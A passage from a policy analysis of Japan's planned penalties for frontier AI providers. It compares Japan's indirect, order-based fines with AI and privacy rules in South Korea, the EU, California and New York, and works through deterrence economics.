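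By 11 November the officials' draft set penalties only for disobeying orders. Kyodo reported that day that the government wanted to be able to deal with "malicious" companies that refuse to talk to it after a problem (relayed by IT Home in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施*, 2026). This suggests that the officials were thinking mainly of companies that would not cooperate, and the complaint in the framework a week later about unanswered inquiries under Article 16 is consistent with this. They seem to have worried less about a provider that fails to take precautions but cooperates fully afterwards.

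The framework then ruled out direct penalties for acts or omissions in developing or using AI. Several of the group's other positions help explain this:

- It considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change Japan's policy of promoting both.
- It wanted existing laws and guidelines to remain the normal response to AI risks, with new rules only for unknown risks or for harm on an unprecedented scale.
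- It regarded quick access to information as essential, so that the government could decide what to do about a threat.
- It wanted to limit the burden on companies by matching foreign rules, protecting trade secrets, setting clear criteria and avoiding duplicate reports.

These are good reasons to exempt researchers and keep the duties narrow, but weaker reasons to spare a careless provider that already sells a powerful service to the public. The plan covers only providers of such services, so the Diet could punish their gross neglect without regulating research. A company might still hesitate to offer its newest model in Japan if a mistake could lead directly to prosecution, and the framework's emphasis on competitiveness suggests the group took this possibility seriously.

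The November outline no longer seems to include the emergency order. None of the accounts of the outline mentions one, and both Kyodo and Faisal describe the recommendation as coming first. The officials' earlier draft would have let the state issue orders "as necessary", which leaves some room for urgent cases. Emergency orders do not require direct penalties, because the state would still punish only disobedience. The working group could therefore restore them without changing its position on neglect, and they would shorten the most dangerous delay in the procedure.

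### What Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions asked for

Anthropic Japan, Google and SB Intuitions, the three companies whose submissions 日本時事新聞 summarised, concentrated on duties and said little about punishment.

Anthropic Japan went furthest in supporting binding rules. It proposed that developers of the most advanced models be legally required to report serious incidents and to publish or file risk reports every six months. It also asked that one evaluation of a model and one report satisfy several countries. Reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 countries launched in 2023, would count towards the legal duty. Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, since it already has to meet foreign requirements and the rules would also bind its main competitors, but that does not make the proposal unsound. If a company already writes a risk report for another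 government, sending it to the Japanese government takes little extra work, and a missed deadline is easy to prove.

Google objected to duties before release but accepted that Japan might require incident reports. It wanted to limit these mainly to cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and to align them with the existing system for reporting cyber incidents. It thought safety standards should apply to every business regardless of size, country of origin or whether it releases its model's weights.

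The argument for Google's position is that AI changes quickly, and a fixed checklist before release could delay useful products without catching the most important risks. But if the government hears only about damage that has already happened in Japan, it will learn nothing from attacks that narrowly failed or that succeeded outside Japan. The framework is broader than Google wanted in one respect, because it would let officials collect information when serious harm may be yet to happen.

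SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company that builds Japanese-language models, asked the government to demand only the information it needs and not to impose an excessive burden where trade secrets are involved. It also asked that foreign providers face the same rules. As a domestic company, it has a commercial interest in that request, but Google also asked for rules that apply regardless of a company's country of origin.

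日本時事新聞 noted how much the framework overlaps with these requests. The framework includes alignment with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets, less duplication and coverage of foreign providers. The submissions are less useful for choosing between direct and indirect penalties. Google's objection to duties before release fits an indirect penalty, which gives a provider time to correct its safeguards after launch. Anthropic's scheduled reports would work better with a direct penalty for failing to file them, because under an indirect penalty a provider could miss the deadline without consequence until the government sent an order.

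### A careless provider that pays nothing

A hypothetical foreign provider has a chatbot with several million users in Japan. In January it releases a new model and skips a round of safety tests, which saves it 300 million yen and two months. The tests would have shown that the model gives working instructions for breaking into hospital computers if a user phrases the request as a training exercise. In March criminals use those instructions to shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital has to turn patients away.

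The provider reports the incident promptly and truthfully. The AI Safety Institute tests the model and confirms the flaw. In May the government recommends stronger safeguards. The provider calls the recommendation too broad and doesn't act on it, so in July the government orders it to fix the flaw within 30 days. The provider complies on the last day.

The company pays no fine, and would pay none even under a cap of 10 billion yen, because it never disobeyed an order. It might be embarrassed if the government published its name after it ignored the recommendation, and the hospital might sue for damages under ordinary civil law. But the AI Promotion Act would not punish it for skipping the tests or for leaving the flaw in place from January to August.

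The provider in this example would have faced a penalty if it had refused to answer a demand for information, lied about when it discovered the flaw, or let the 30 days pass. The penalty would then have punished it for defying or deceiving the government, rather than for the decision that put the hospital at risk.

South Korea would treat this provider similarly, since its ministry must also issue an order before it can fine a developer over the safety of a large model. The thirty-to-one ratio between the two caps would therefore make no difference. The EU's AI Act and the Californian law in the working group's comparison penalize violations of the duties themselves, so a regulator there could consider punishing the provider for skipping the tests, if doing so broke one of those duties.

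### Why sparing the provider may still make sense

A direct penalty might have made the provider less willing to report the attack, because its report would have supplied evidence for prosecuting it. Its lawyers would probably have advised it to disclose as little as possible. Under an indirect penalty, the provider can tell the government what went wrong without confessing to an offence. This is a strong argument when the government most urgently needs information, and the working group placed that need near the centre of its plan.

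This argument depends on a real penalty for concealment. A provider that reports an incident still faces an inspection, bad publicity and perhaps an expensive order, all of which it can avoid by staying silent if nobody finds out. The Diet would therefore need to punish providers for hiding a serious incident, even if it does not punish them for the incident itself. South Korea already allows direct fines for breaches of simple duties such as notifying users, and a failure to report would suit a direct fine equally well if the law clearly defined a serious incident.

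Indirect penalties also avoid punishing bad luck. A determined attacker can sometimes defeat good safeguards, and after a disaster a court may find it hard to tell neglect from a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Under a direct penalty, prosecutors would have to prove what the provider should have known about a technology that changes every few months, which is much harder than proving that it received a clear order and missed the deadline.

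The drawback is greatest for the rare and severe harms that the group chose to cover, because the penalty it chose applies only after the government has spotted a problem and waited for the provider to respond. A company can correct a wrongly labeled image after an order with little lost, but no order can undo a biological attack. The framework would let officials act on a possibility of harm, so they could reduce this drawback by demanding information early and issuing recommendations before anyone is hurt. They would then need the staff and technical knowledge to find flaws that the provider had missed or ignored.

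A provider could also obey each order and then repeat the mistake. Suppose an order concerns one model, and four months later the provider replaces it with a new one that has a similar weakness. Unless the order covers later models, the government would have to start again with another recommendation. The Diet could solve this by allowing orders that require lasting changes to a company's testing procedures, or by letting officials skip the recommendation when a provider repeats a breach.

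### How to tell whether the design is failing

The number of fines will be a poor measure of whether the law works. If Japan imposes none in the first three years, providers may have taken good care from the beginning, or they may equally have ignored their duties and complied only after receiving an order, like the provider in the example.

The government would learn more by examining models before it contacts their providers. The AI Safety Institute could test each new model at release, using methods the provider does not know in advance, and test it again after any recommendation. If models usually arrive with weak safeguards and improve only after officials intervene, the threat of a fine is getting providers to follow orders but not encouraging them to take care beforehand. Several recommendations to one company about the same kind of flaw would also suggest this.

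Officials can probably detect concealment too. Security researchers or victims might reveal serious incidents that the provider never reported. Officials could also compare Japanese reports with those the same companies file in Europe and California, although an incident abroad will not always have affected Japan. If companies regularly report late, or only after a newspaper has published the story, the reporting duty needs a stronger and more direct penalty.

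A higher cap could by itself solve only one of these problems, a rise in the number of disobeyed orders. Such a rise would mean that providers had chosen to pay the fine rather than bear the cost of obeying, or had concluded that Japan could not collect it.

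## Choosing between a fixed cap, a share of revenue and repeated fines

How much a provider loses by continuing to disobey an order depends on the form of the fine as well as its size. Suppose the government orders a provider to switch off a function that earns 2 million yen a day in Japan, and the provider refuses for a year, earning 730 million yen. Under a fixed cap, the fine would be at most 100 million yen, however long the provider refused. A penalty of 3 million yen a day would come to almost 1.1 billion yen over the year. If the fine were a share of revenue, its size would depend on which revenue the law counts. Three per cent of what the function earned is only 22 million yen, while 3% of a large developer's worldwide turnover could be many billions.

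Japan seems to be heading for a fixed cap, and the reported amount looks like one that its drafters have used before.

### Where the figure of 100 million yen probably comes from

The fine and prison term that Faisal reports have precedents in Japan's privacy law (the Act on the Protection of Personal Information) and in the Information Distribution Platform Act. Since April 2025, the platform law has required the largest online platforms to deal promptly with requests to remove harmful posts. Under both laws, an individual who defies an order faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen, and the company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. The platform law also follows a similar procedure to the AI plan. The minister designates large services, recommends improvements, and issues an order if a platform ignores the recommendation without good reason.

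A 2020 amendment set the privacy law's current penalties. Before then, defying an order carried up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, and a company could not be fined more than an individual, according to an official summary on Japanese Law Translation, the government's site for English versions of Japanese laws. The amendment raised the maximum fine for companies to 100 million yen, more than 300 times the old one. The reason given in the summary is that companies can afford to pay more than individuals.

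Companies can face criminal fines because of the dual punishment provision (*ryobatsu kitei*), which lets a court fine an employer as well as punish the employee who committed the offence. For decades the employer's maximum fine matched the employee's, which kept corporate fines very low. The Diet began to separate the two in 1992, when it raised the maximum fine for a company that joined a cartel from 5 million to 100 million yen. Drafters have since been able to set high fines for companies without exposing employees to the same fine.

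Ministries also have a strong incentive to copy existing figures, because the usual amount needs little explanation. A ministry that wants criminal penalties in a bill consults the Ministry of Justice, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau then examines the text. Both compare the proposed penalty with those for similar offences, since it is hard to justify punishing the same kind of disobedience ten times as heavily in one statute as in another.

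The match makes Faisal's thinly sourced figure more believable, since a Japanese drafter would choose that amount by default. It also suggests that nobody based the amount on the damage advanced AI could do or on what a developer would gain by defying an order. Japan's 100 million yen may come from a drafting convention, while South Korea's 30 million won seems to have come from a political bargain.

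The convention allows higher fines than those in the two matching laws. Under the Antimonopoly Act, a company that defies a final order to end a cartel can be fined up to 300 million yen, and it can face criminal fines of up to 500 million yen for joining the cartel. The maximum for a company involved in stealing trade secrets for use abroad is 1 billion yen. The Diet could therefore triple the reported AI fine and still have a Japanese precedent for punishing defiance of an order at that level. It could argue that ignoring an order about a model that helps people make biological weapons is at least as serious as ignoring one about price-fixing.

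Copying the privacy law's fines would cause a worse problem for reports. The law's 2020 amendment raised the fine for filing a false report only from 300,000 to 500,000 yen, and did not extend the much higher maximum for companies to that offence. If the AI bill copied the whole scale, a provider that lied to the government about an attack would face a fine of at most 500,000 yen (about $3,100), roughly a seventh of South Korea's cap. False reports would then carry the weakest penalty, even though they can prevent an order from ever being issued. The planned penalty for false reports is still unknown, so this is only a possibility.

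### What a fixed cap does well, and how it fails

A fixed cap is easy to write and apply. The court does not need accounts from a foreign parent company or have to decide which sales count. A provider and its insurer know the largest possible fine in advance. A fixed cap also combines easily with a prison term, because Japanese criminal courts already choose fines within statutory limits.

Before the Japanese government planned any penalties, it saw some value in certainty. In an interim report of February 2025, the Cabinet Office published the conclusions of the expert panels that prepared the AI Promotion Act. The panels accepted that penalties make rules more effective, but warned that penalties can hold back the field being regulated. Punishable rules are also slow to change, because legislators need time to define their scope clearly. The panels thought Japanese companies took compliance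 so seriously that new regulation might make them more hesitant than necessary about research and new services.

That concern supports a modest maximum for companies that would obey anyway, but it is less persuasive for the few large providers the plan targets. A single amount cannot suit both groups. A fine large enough to matter to a global developer might bankrupt a small Japanese one. Judges can fine the small company less than the cap, but they cannot fine the large one more. Inflation also reduces the real value of any fixed cap until the Diet amends the law.

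Another failure is that the privacy law's cap has had few chances to influence anyone, because the regulator rarely issued orders. Katsuya Uga, an administrative-law scholar and former Supreme Court justice, explained in the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the regulator could issue an ordinary order only if a company had ignored a recommendation without good reason and serious harm to someone's rights was imminent. The regulator could skip the recommendation in an emergency, but it had done so only once in about 20 years.

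Uga also criticised indirect penalties for doing little to deter a company before it receives an order. The Diet responded in July 2026 by making orders easier to issue and adding direct criminal penalties for some conduct, such as obtaining personal data for an improper purpose. Uga would also have dropped the requirement to issue a recommendation before an order, since officials could still give informal advice.

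The working group is therefore proposing nearly the same arrangement for AI that the Diet has just found too weak for privacy. The comparison is imperfect, because privacy violations are far more numerous than dangerous AI models, and a regulator with only a few providers to watch may act more readily. But the conditions for issuing an order could matter more than the cap. If the AI bill allowed orders only when harm was imminent, as the old privacy rule did, officials would often have to wait until it was too late to prevent an attack, and the maximum fine would make little difference.

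### California and New York use fixed caps for direct violations

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also has a fixed cap. Since January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

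The maximum is about 1.6 times the reported Japanese figure, but California's attorney general does not need to issue an order first. A developer risks the penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident, makes certain false or misleading statements about risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. The last rule helps with the difficulty of defining adequate care in Japan's plan, because the company writes the standard and the state punishes it for not keeping to it. The drawback is that a cautious legal department can promise very little, using phrases such as "where appropriate" that make the framework hard to violate.

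Legislators sometimes copy one another's caps, as New York's did with the RAISE Act. The state legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended maximums are $1 million and $3 million. The change gave developers more consistent rules across two large states, but it cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

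Japan's working group also wants its rules to fit those of other countries. Consistent reporting forms and deadlines would save providers work without making anyone less safe. There is less reason to match penalties, since a higher maximum fine in one country does not require a company to do anything differently. If Japan does take its cap from the American states, it should also consider which conduct they punish. In California, a provider that conceals a serious incident from the state risks a penalty of up to $1 million, even if no official has asked about it.

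New York's higher maximum for later violations is a simple improvement on a flat cap, because a repeated failure is more likely than a first one to be a decision rather than a mistake. Reports on the Japanese plan don't mention such an increase.

### The European Union's share of worldwide turnover

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. Below that, the limit is 15 million euros, so a company with almost no sales can still face a substantial fine.

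The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, and also for refusing to supply information, supplying false information, denying access to a model that officials want to evaluate, or failing to carry out measures they have requested. The EU therefore uses a share of turnover even for the kind of disobedience that Japan wants to punish with a fixed sum. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

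The main advantage of a share of revenue is that the maximum fine grows with the company. Legislators do not need to guess how large AI developers will be in ten years, and the limit can be high for a large company without exposing a start-up to a fine that would ruin it. Basing the limit on worldwide turnover also prevents a company from lowering it by booking local sales through a subsidiary elsewhere.

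Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's AI is, though. A developer that gives away a powerful open-weight model may earn little from it, while a company with enormous advertising or cloud sales could face a very high maximum fine over a minor AI product. Some AI developers also have high revenue but still lose money. The revenue figure can itself be disputed when a partner resells the model, because one company may count the customer's full payment and another only its own share. The fixed minimum of 15 million euros helps with providers that have low revenue, but a regulator must still decide what fine would be proportionate for a large one.

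The duties on new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to show whether the Commission will impose fines close to the maximum, so Japan cannot yet use European results as evidence for or against this form of penalty.

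The difference in exposure could still affect Japan before the Commission fines anyone. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft law that Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) wrote for an AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, considered what might happen if an American developer's model caused trouble in several countries. The developer would deal first with the Western authorities that had legal powers over it, and Japan would receive less information, later. Any penalty in Japanese law should reduce that disadvantage. But if the same engineers had to answer two urgent requests, the company would have an obvious reason to start with the authority that can fine it 3% of its turnover.

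### Why Japanese surcharges follow unlawful gains

Japan already uses percentages to set surcharges, though not criminal fines. The Antimonopoly Act has included a surcharge since 1977. For a cartel, the usual rate is 10% of the member's sales of the affected goods or services over up to ten years. In March 2023 the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, ordered Chugoku Electric Power to pay 70.7 billion yen, about 700 times the reported AI fine, for its part in a cartel among power companies.

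The surcharge formula is meant to take away the extra money each cartel member earns because the cartel raises prices above the competitive level. Sales are a practical measure of that gain because the total overcharge grows with the amount sold. On this view, the surcharge returns the company to roughly the position it would have been in without the cartel, and the criminal courts handle punishment.

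The distinction matters because Article 39 of Japan's constitution forbids punishing someone twice for the same crime. Lawyers long worried that imposing a surcharge on a company that a court had also fined might breach it. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that a cartel member could be made to pay both, and in 2005 that the surcharge did not have to equal the actual gain. The Diet raised the cartel rate from 6% to 10% that year and required the regulator to deduct half of any criminal fine from the surcharge. The theory is considerably looser than it was in 1977, but it still influences what officials feel able to propose.

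The smartphone software law, which has applied in full since December 2025 and covers Apple and Google, sets higher surcharge rates. If either company illegally obstructs rival app stores or payment systems, for example, the regulator can impose a surcharge of 20% of the relevant sales in Japan, rising to 30% for a repeated violation. The ordinary rate for a monopolist that excludes its competitors is 6%. The Diet was therefore willing to set a far higher rate for a small group of powerful foreign companies, and the providers that the AI plan targets also fit that description.

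Even so, the smartphone law deals with conduct that earns money. When a company blocks a rival payment system, it collects commission that it might otherwise lose, and officials can base the surcharge on that commission. By contrast, an AI provider whose model gives dangerous answers to a few criminals may gain no extra customers as a result, and its sales would be much the same if it had tested the model properly. A surcharge of ten per cent of its revenue would then have no clear connection with what it gained by neglecting safety, and officials would have to defend the surcharge as a punishment.

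The law could define the gain as the money the provider saved. The hypothetical provider that skipped a round of tests saved 300 million yen, so its surcharge would be three times the reported cap. To calculate that amount, officials would need to know which tests the provider should have run and what they would have cost, and to put a value on releasing the model two months earlier. The largest difficulty is that the harm to a hospital or to the public may be thousands of times the saving. Taking back 300 million yen would only cancel the provider's advantage over a careful competitor, and if officials missed some violations, skipping tests would still be profitable on average.

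### The privacy surcharge of July 2026 leaves out poor security

The Diet recently faced a similar problem when it revised the privacy law. The revision, passed on 10 July 2026, introduces a surcharge equal to the profits that a company earned by illegally obtaining or using personal data. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reported that the surcharge applies only to serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people, a limit that reflects business concerns about discouraging legitimate use of data. The revision also lets companies use personal data without consent for statistical analysis and AI development.

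Hirokazu Yoshida, a security specialist at the company CloudNative, gives the detail that matters most for AI in *改正個人情報保護法に備える* (2026). The surcharge covers four kinds of violation:

- improper use of personal data;
- improper acquisition;
- illegally passing it to others;
- breaking the conditions of the new exemption for statistics and AI development.

Japan's privacy law imposes no surcharge on a company for poor security that lets hackers steal its customers' data. Such poor security is the law's closest equivalent to an AI provider neglecting the safety of its model. The exclusion is a Japanese policy choice rather than a necessary feature of privacy surcharges, since South Korea imposed one on SK Telecom for weak security.

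Businesses influenced that decision. Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the upper house, complained in committee on 24 June that the government had weakened the surcharge after companies objected, and had dropped a plan for group lawsuits on behalf of victims, according to the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (*課徴金制度 後退させぬ*, 2026). The newspaper is partisan, but the Jiji dispatch carried by Tuoi Tre News also attributes the surcharge's narrow scope to business concerns. Uga, who supported the revision overall, also regretted the limits.

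The law firm Miyake, in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo.22* (2026), describes the revision as making data easier to use while strengthening enforcement through orders, surcharges and heavier penalties. The AI plan takes a similar approach, since the government wants to keep promoting the technology but intervene more firmly when something goes wrong. However, the plan seems to include only orders and criminal penalties, not surcharges.

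One practical reason to choose a criminal fine over a surcharge may be time. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, began the review that produced the revision in November 2023, according to its *個人情報保護法 いわゆる3年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026). The Diet passed the law two years and eight months later, and the surcharge may not begin until July 2028. The AI working group produced its November outline 30 days after its first meeting. A surcharge for AI would need a formula, rules on which sales count, and staff to calculate the result. Drafters who want a bill ready for early 2027 can copy a criminal fine much faster.

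### The surcharge that three working-group members once proposed

Three members of the working group, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada and the Hitotsubashi University professor Naoto Ikegai, were among the five people who wrote the more ambitious draft of February 2024. That draft would have had the state designate the developers of certain large AI models and require them to set up safety arrangements, including internal and external testing for the most dangerous uses. Developers would have reported regularly to the state or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute. Officials could have demanded further information and inspected a developer's premises if it broke its duties or an incident occurred.

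For enforcement, Tonomura and colleagues proposed both surcharges and criminal penalties, but they left open the amounts and when criminal punishment would be appropriate. The draft is also inconsistent about what would trigger these sanctions. Its detailed page refers to breaches of the reporting duty or of orders, whereas its summary refers to breaches of duties and orders in general. Read broadly, the summary would have allowed the state to penalise a developer for failing to set up proper safety arrangements, even if the developer had not disobeyed an order.

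The 2026 plan keeps much of that structure, including designation, reports and inspections, but no account of the plan mentions the surcharge. The draft framework described by 日本時事新聞 refers to *bassoku*, which would not normally include a surcharge. The framework gives no reason for leaving surcharges out. They would be compatible with its position on indirect penalties, because the state could impose a surcharge for disobeying an order.

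An order makes the calculation easier. If the government orders a provider to suspend a service by 1 July and the provider keeps selling it until 30 September, the sales from those three months are a reasonable measure of what it gained by disobeying. The surcharge could take all or a high percentage of that revenue. This would fit the Japanese theory much better than a surcharge for neglect, and the amount would rise for as long as the provider kept disobeying.

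The surcharge would work less well when the order concerns only a safeguard. A provider that refuses to add a filter against cyberattacks may earn nearly all its revenue from customers who would have used the filtered model anyway. Officials could use a fixed percentage, as the competition authority does, but that would reopen the argument about what the percentage represents. The Diet could reserve the surcharge, which grows with profit, for orders to suspend a service or function, where disobedience is most profitable, and keep criminal fines for the rest.

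### Daily penalties and fresh orders

A daily penalty adds up until the company obeys. It suits an order particularly well because an order is meant to change what the company does next. The regulator does not need to predict how long the company will resist, and the company can stop the charge at any time by obeying.

The best-known example of repeated fines in technology is the European Commission's dispute with Microsoft. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information needed to make their products work with Windows. It later decided that Microsoft had not complied and fined it 1.5 million euros a day from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006, a total of 280.5 million euros. In 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft another 899 million euros, which a court later reduced to 860 million.

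This case also shows the main weakness of daily penalties, which is that the two sides can disagree about whether the company has complied. Microsoft had supplied documents, and the dispute was over whether they were good enough. An order to "strengthen safeguards" against cyberattacks would lead to the same kind of dispute. The government would need to set a requirement that officials could check, such as a test that the model must pass. Otherwise, a provider could owe years of penalties for honestly misunderstanding the order. The daily penalty must also exceed what the company earns each day by disobeying. If it were 1 million yen, the provider in the opening example would still gain 1 million yen a day after paying it, however long it refused to comply.

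Daily penalties have almost disappeared from Japanese administrative law. Before the Second World War, officials had a general power to threaten repeated fines until someone obeyed, but Japan abolished it in 1948. Law textbooks still give the example of a clause in the Sabo Act of 1897, on erosion control, which allows a maximum of 500 yen. Civil courts do use daily payments to enforce judgments. In a dispute over the floodgates at Isahaya Bay, courts made the Japanese state pay fishermen up to 900,000 yen a day for keeping the gates closed. The state paid more than 1.2 billion yen in all but never opened the gates, partly because another court had forbidden it to open them.

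Daily penalties are therefore familiar to Japanese lawyers, but the drafters of an AI bill would have no recent regulatory model to copy. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, Faisal and the 18 November framework don't mention them. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no daily penalty in its penalty chapter. The EU's AI Act also lacks one for general-purpose models, although the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

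Repeated orders could have a similar effect, but more slowly. If a provider missed an order's deadline, the government could issue a new order, and defying that one would be a separate offence. Under Japan's Penal Code, a court that convicts a company of several offences can generally fine it up to the sum of the maximums, so defying ten orders could raise the limit from 100 million yen to 1 billion. In the opening example, the provider earns about 60 million yen a month from the function, so it would do better to obey if each month brought a new order and a possible fine of 100 million yen. If the function earned 5 million yen a day, or about 150 million a month, the provider would still do better to defy the orders.

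Accounts of the plan mention neither a ban on repeated orders nor a provision for them. Unless the bill says otherwise, officials would usually have to let the company respond before each order, and might have to start each time with another recommendation. Prosecutors would have to prove every offence. A defence lawyer could also argue that several nearly identical orders about one flaw are a single order, split up to evade the cap. The Diet could avoid that dispute by stating that each further month of disobedience counts as a new offence. This would add only one clause to the criminal penalty that Japan already seems to be planning, whereas a surcharge would need a new system of calculation.

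### The caps side by side

The dollar amounts below are approximate. For the percentages, the dollar maximum depends on the company's sales.

| Law | Maximum in local currency | In dollars | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | $21,000 | Failing to give advance notice of AI or appoint a domestic representative, or disobeying an order |
| Japan, planned AI amendment | 100 million yen, as Faisal reports | $628,000 | Disobeying an order |
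| Japan, personal information law | 100 million yen | $628,000 | Disobeying an order |
| Japan, online platform law | 100 million yen | $628,000 | Disobeying an order |
| Japan, Antimonopoly Act, criminal fine | 300 million yen | $1.9 million | Disobeying a final order to end a cartel |
| Japan, Antimonopoly Act, surcharge | Usually 10% of affected sales | Varies | Joining a cartel |
| Japan, smartphone software law, surcharge | 20% of relevant sales in Japan; 30% for a repeat | Varies | Illegally obstructing rival app stores or payment systems, among other violations |
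| Japan, revised privacy law, surcharge not yet in force | The profit from the violation | Varies | Four kinds of data misuse, in serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Failing to publish required documents, report incidents or follow the company's own safety framework, or making certain false statements |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million | Breaching the act's safety and reporting duties |
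| EU, AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | At least $17 million | Breaching a duty, refusing information or access, or failing to take requested measures |

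## Calculating how large a fine must be to deter

The caps in these laws range from $21,000 to well over $1 billion for a company with enough revenue. A company deciding whether to obey an order considers the size of the fine, the likelihood of having to pay it, and the cost of obeying. Economists compare these with a simple formula. By that formula, 100 million yen could persuade a large developer to file a report but would be far too little to make it suspend a popular service.

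### What a company gains and risks by disobeying

Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that a punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offence. The economist Gary Becker turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), a reprint of that article, he assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but different things to gain and lose.

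For a company that has received an order, the model needs three quantities:

- G, what the company gains by disobeying;
- F, the size of the fine;
- p, the probability that the state imposes the fine and collects it.

A company that disobeys keeps its gain, G, and with probability p pays a fine, F, so its average net gain is G − p × F. If it cares only about money, it will obey when the expected penalty, p × F, is greater than G. A fine of $1 million that the state collects half the time has an expected penalty of $500,000, the same as a fine of $500,000 that the state always collects.

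The fine must therefore exceed G/p to deter the company. If the state collects one fine in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

A government can increase the expected penalty by raising either the fine or the probability of imposing it. Becker pointed out that a higher probability takes more police, judges and court time, while a higher fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in the model is an extremely high fine that the state imposes very rarely. A legal cap rules out such a fine. Once the fine has reached the cap, the government can strengthen deterrence only by raising the probability, which can't exceed 1. If the gain from breaking the law is larger than the cap, breaking it remains profitable even when every offender is fined.

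### Setting the fine by the harm

The fine can also be set so that a company takes account of the harm it does to others. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) call this harm h in their survey of the economics of enforcement, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. The expected penalty equals the harm when F = h/p, where F is the fine and p is the probability that a violation leads to one. A violation that causes $1 million of harm and leads to a fine half the time would call for a fine of $2 million.

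This rule can produce a very different fine from G/p. A factory that saves $3 million by polluting and causes $1 million of harm would pay a fine based on harm and keep polluting. Polinsky and Shavell count that as the best outcome, because the saving exceeds the damage. They acknowledge that some economists refuse to count an offender's gain as a benefit to society, in which case the fine should deter much more strongly, perhaps completely.

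A government that orders a provider to stop its model from explaining how to make a biological weapon wants the provider to comply, not to pay a fine and continue. The fine for disobeying such an order should therefore at least exceed G/p. The harm is more useful for setting penalties relative to one another.

Disobeying an order usually creates a risk of harm rather than certain harm, since the attack officials fear may never happen. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The state could fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using it, whether or not it ruptures. Both fines deter equally well in theory, but the owner is more likely to be able to afford $1 million. Japan's plan resembles the fine for using the tank, because a provider could owe a fine even if no one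 has been hurt.

### Why defying an order is easier to punish than neglect

The working group's choice of an indirect penalty changes the calculation because it is easier to tell that a company has defied an order than that it has neglected safety, which officials may never discover. Officials know which company they told to act and when the deadline passed, and they can check whether a required report has arrived or whether a chatbot they ordered offline still works.

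It therefore helps to split p into d, the probability that the government detects the violation, and c, the probability that a detected violation ends in a fine the company pays. For open defiance, d is close to 1. Most of the doubt is about c, because prosecutors may not bring a case, a court may acquit, and a company with few assets in Japan may not pay.

Polinsky and Shavell have a version of the formula for enforcement in two stages, which also includes the state's costs. In the notation used here, it is:

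F = H/(d × c) + s/c + k

The letter s is the cost of investigating and prosecuting a detected violation, and k is the cost of imposing the fine. The formula divides each cost by the chance that the offender will eventually pay, measured at the moment that cost arises.

Suppose a provider ignores an order to fix a flaw, and the delay creates a 1% chance of an attack that would cause $200 million of damage. The expected harm is $2 million. Prosecution costs the state $200,000, imposing the fine costs $50,000, and half of all detected violations end in payment. The fine should be $4.45 million if officials are certain to notice the violation, and $20.45 million if they have a one-in-five chance of noticing it. Certain detection cuts the necessary fine by more than three quarters, but even the smaller amount is about seven times the reported Japanese cap.

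Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily make a wrongdoer pay more than the harm only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A company that openly defies an order has little chance of escaping notice, so Japan would have less reason to multiply its fine to make up for undetected cases. It would still need a large fine wherever the gain or the harm is large.

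*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar formula to India's data protection law and reaches a different conclusion. In its illustration, a company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying. It has a 15% chance of suffering a breach and being punished, which would cost it 2.5 billion rupees in fines and 1 billion in lost reputation. The expected cost is 525 million rupees, about five times the saving, and even a 3% chance would make compliance worthwhile. With fines that large, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters most. Under Japan's plan, by contrast, officials would easily detect defiance by a large developer but could impose only a small fine.

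Visibility helps less when an order is vague, and it doesn't help with neglect before an order is issued. The calculations below therefore cover only the decision to defy an order.

### Three illustrations

The companies and costs in these examples are hypothetical. The Japanese cap is 100 million yen ($628,000), as Faisal reported, and the Korean cap is 30 million won ($21,000). Each example assumes that the court imposes the maximum fine.

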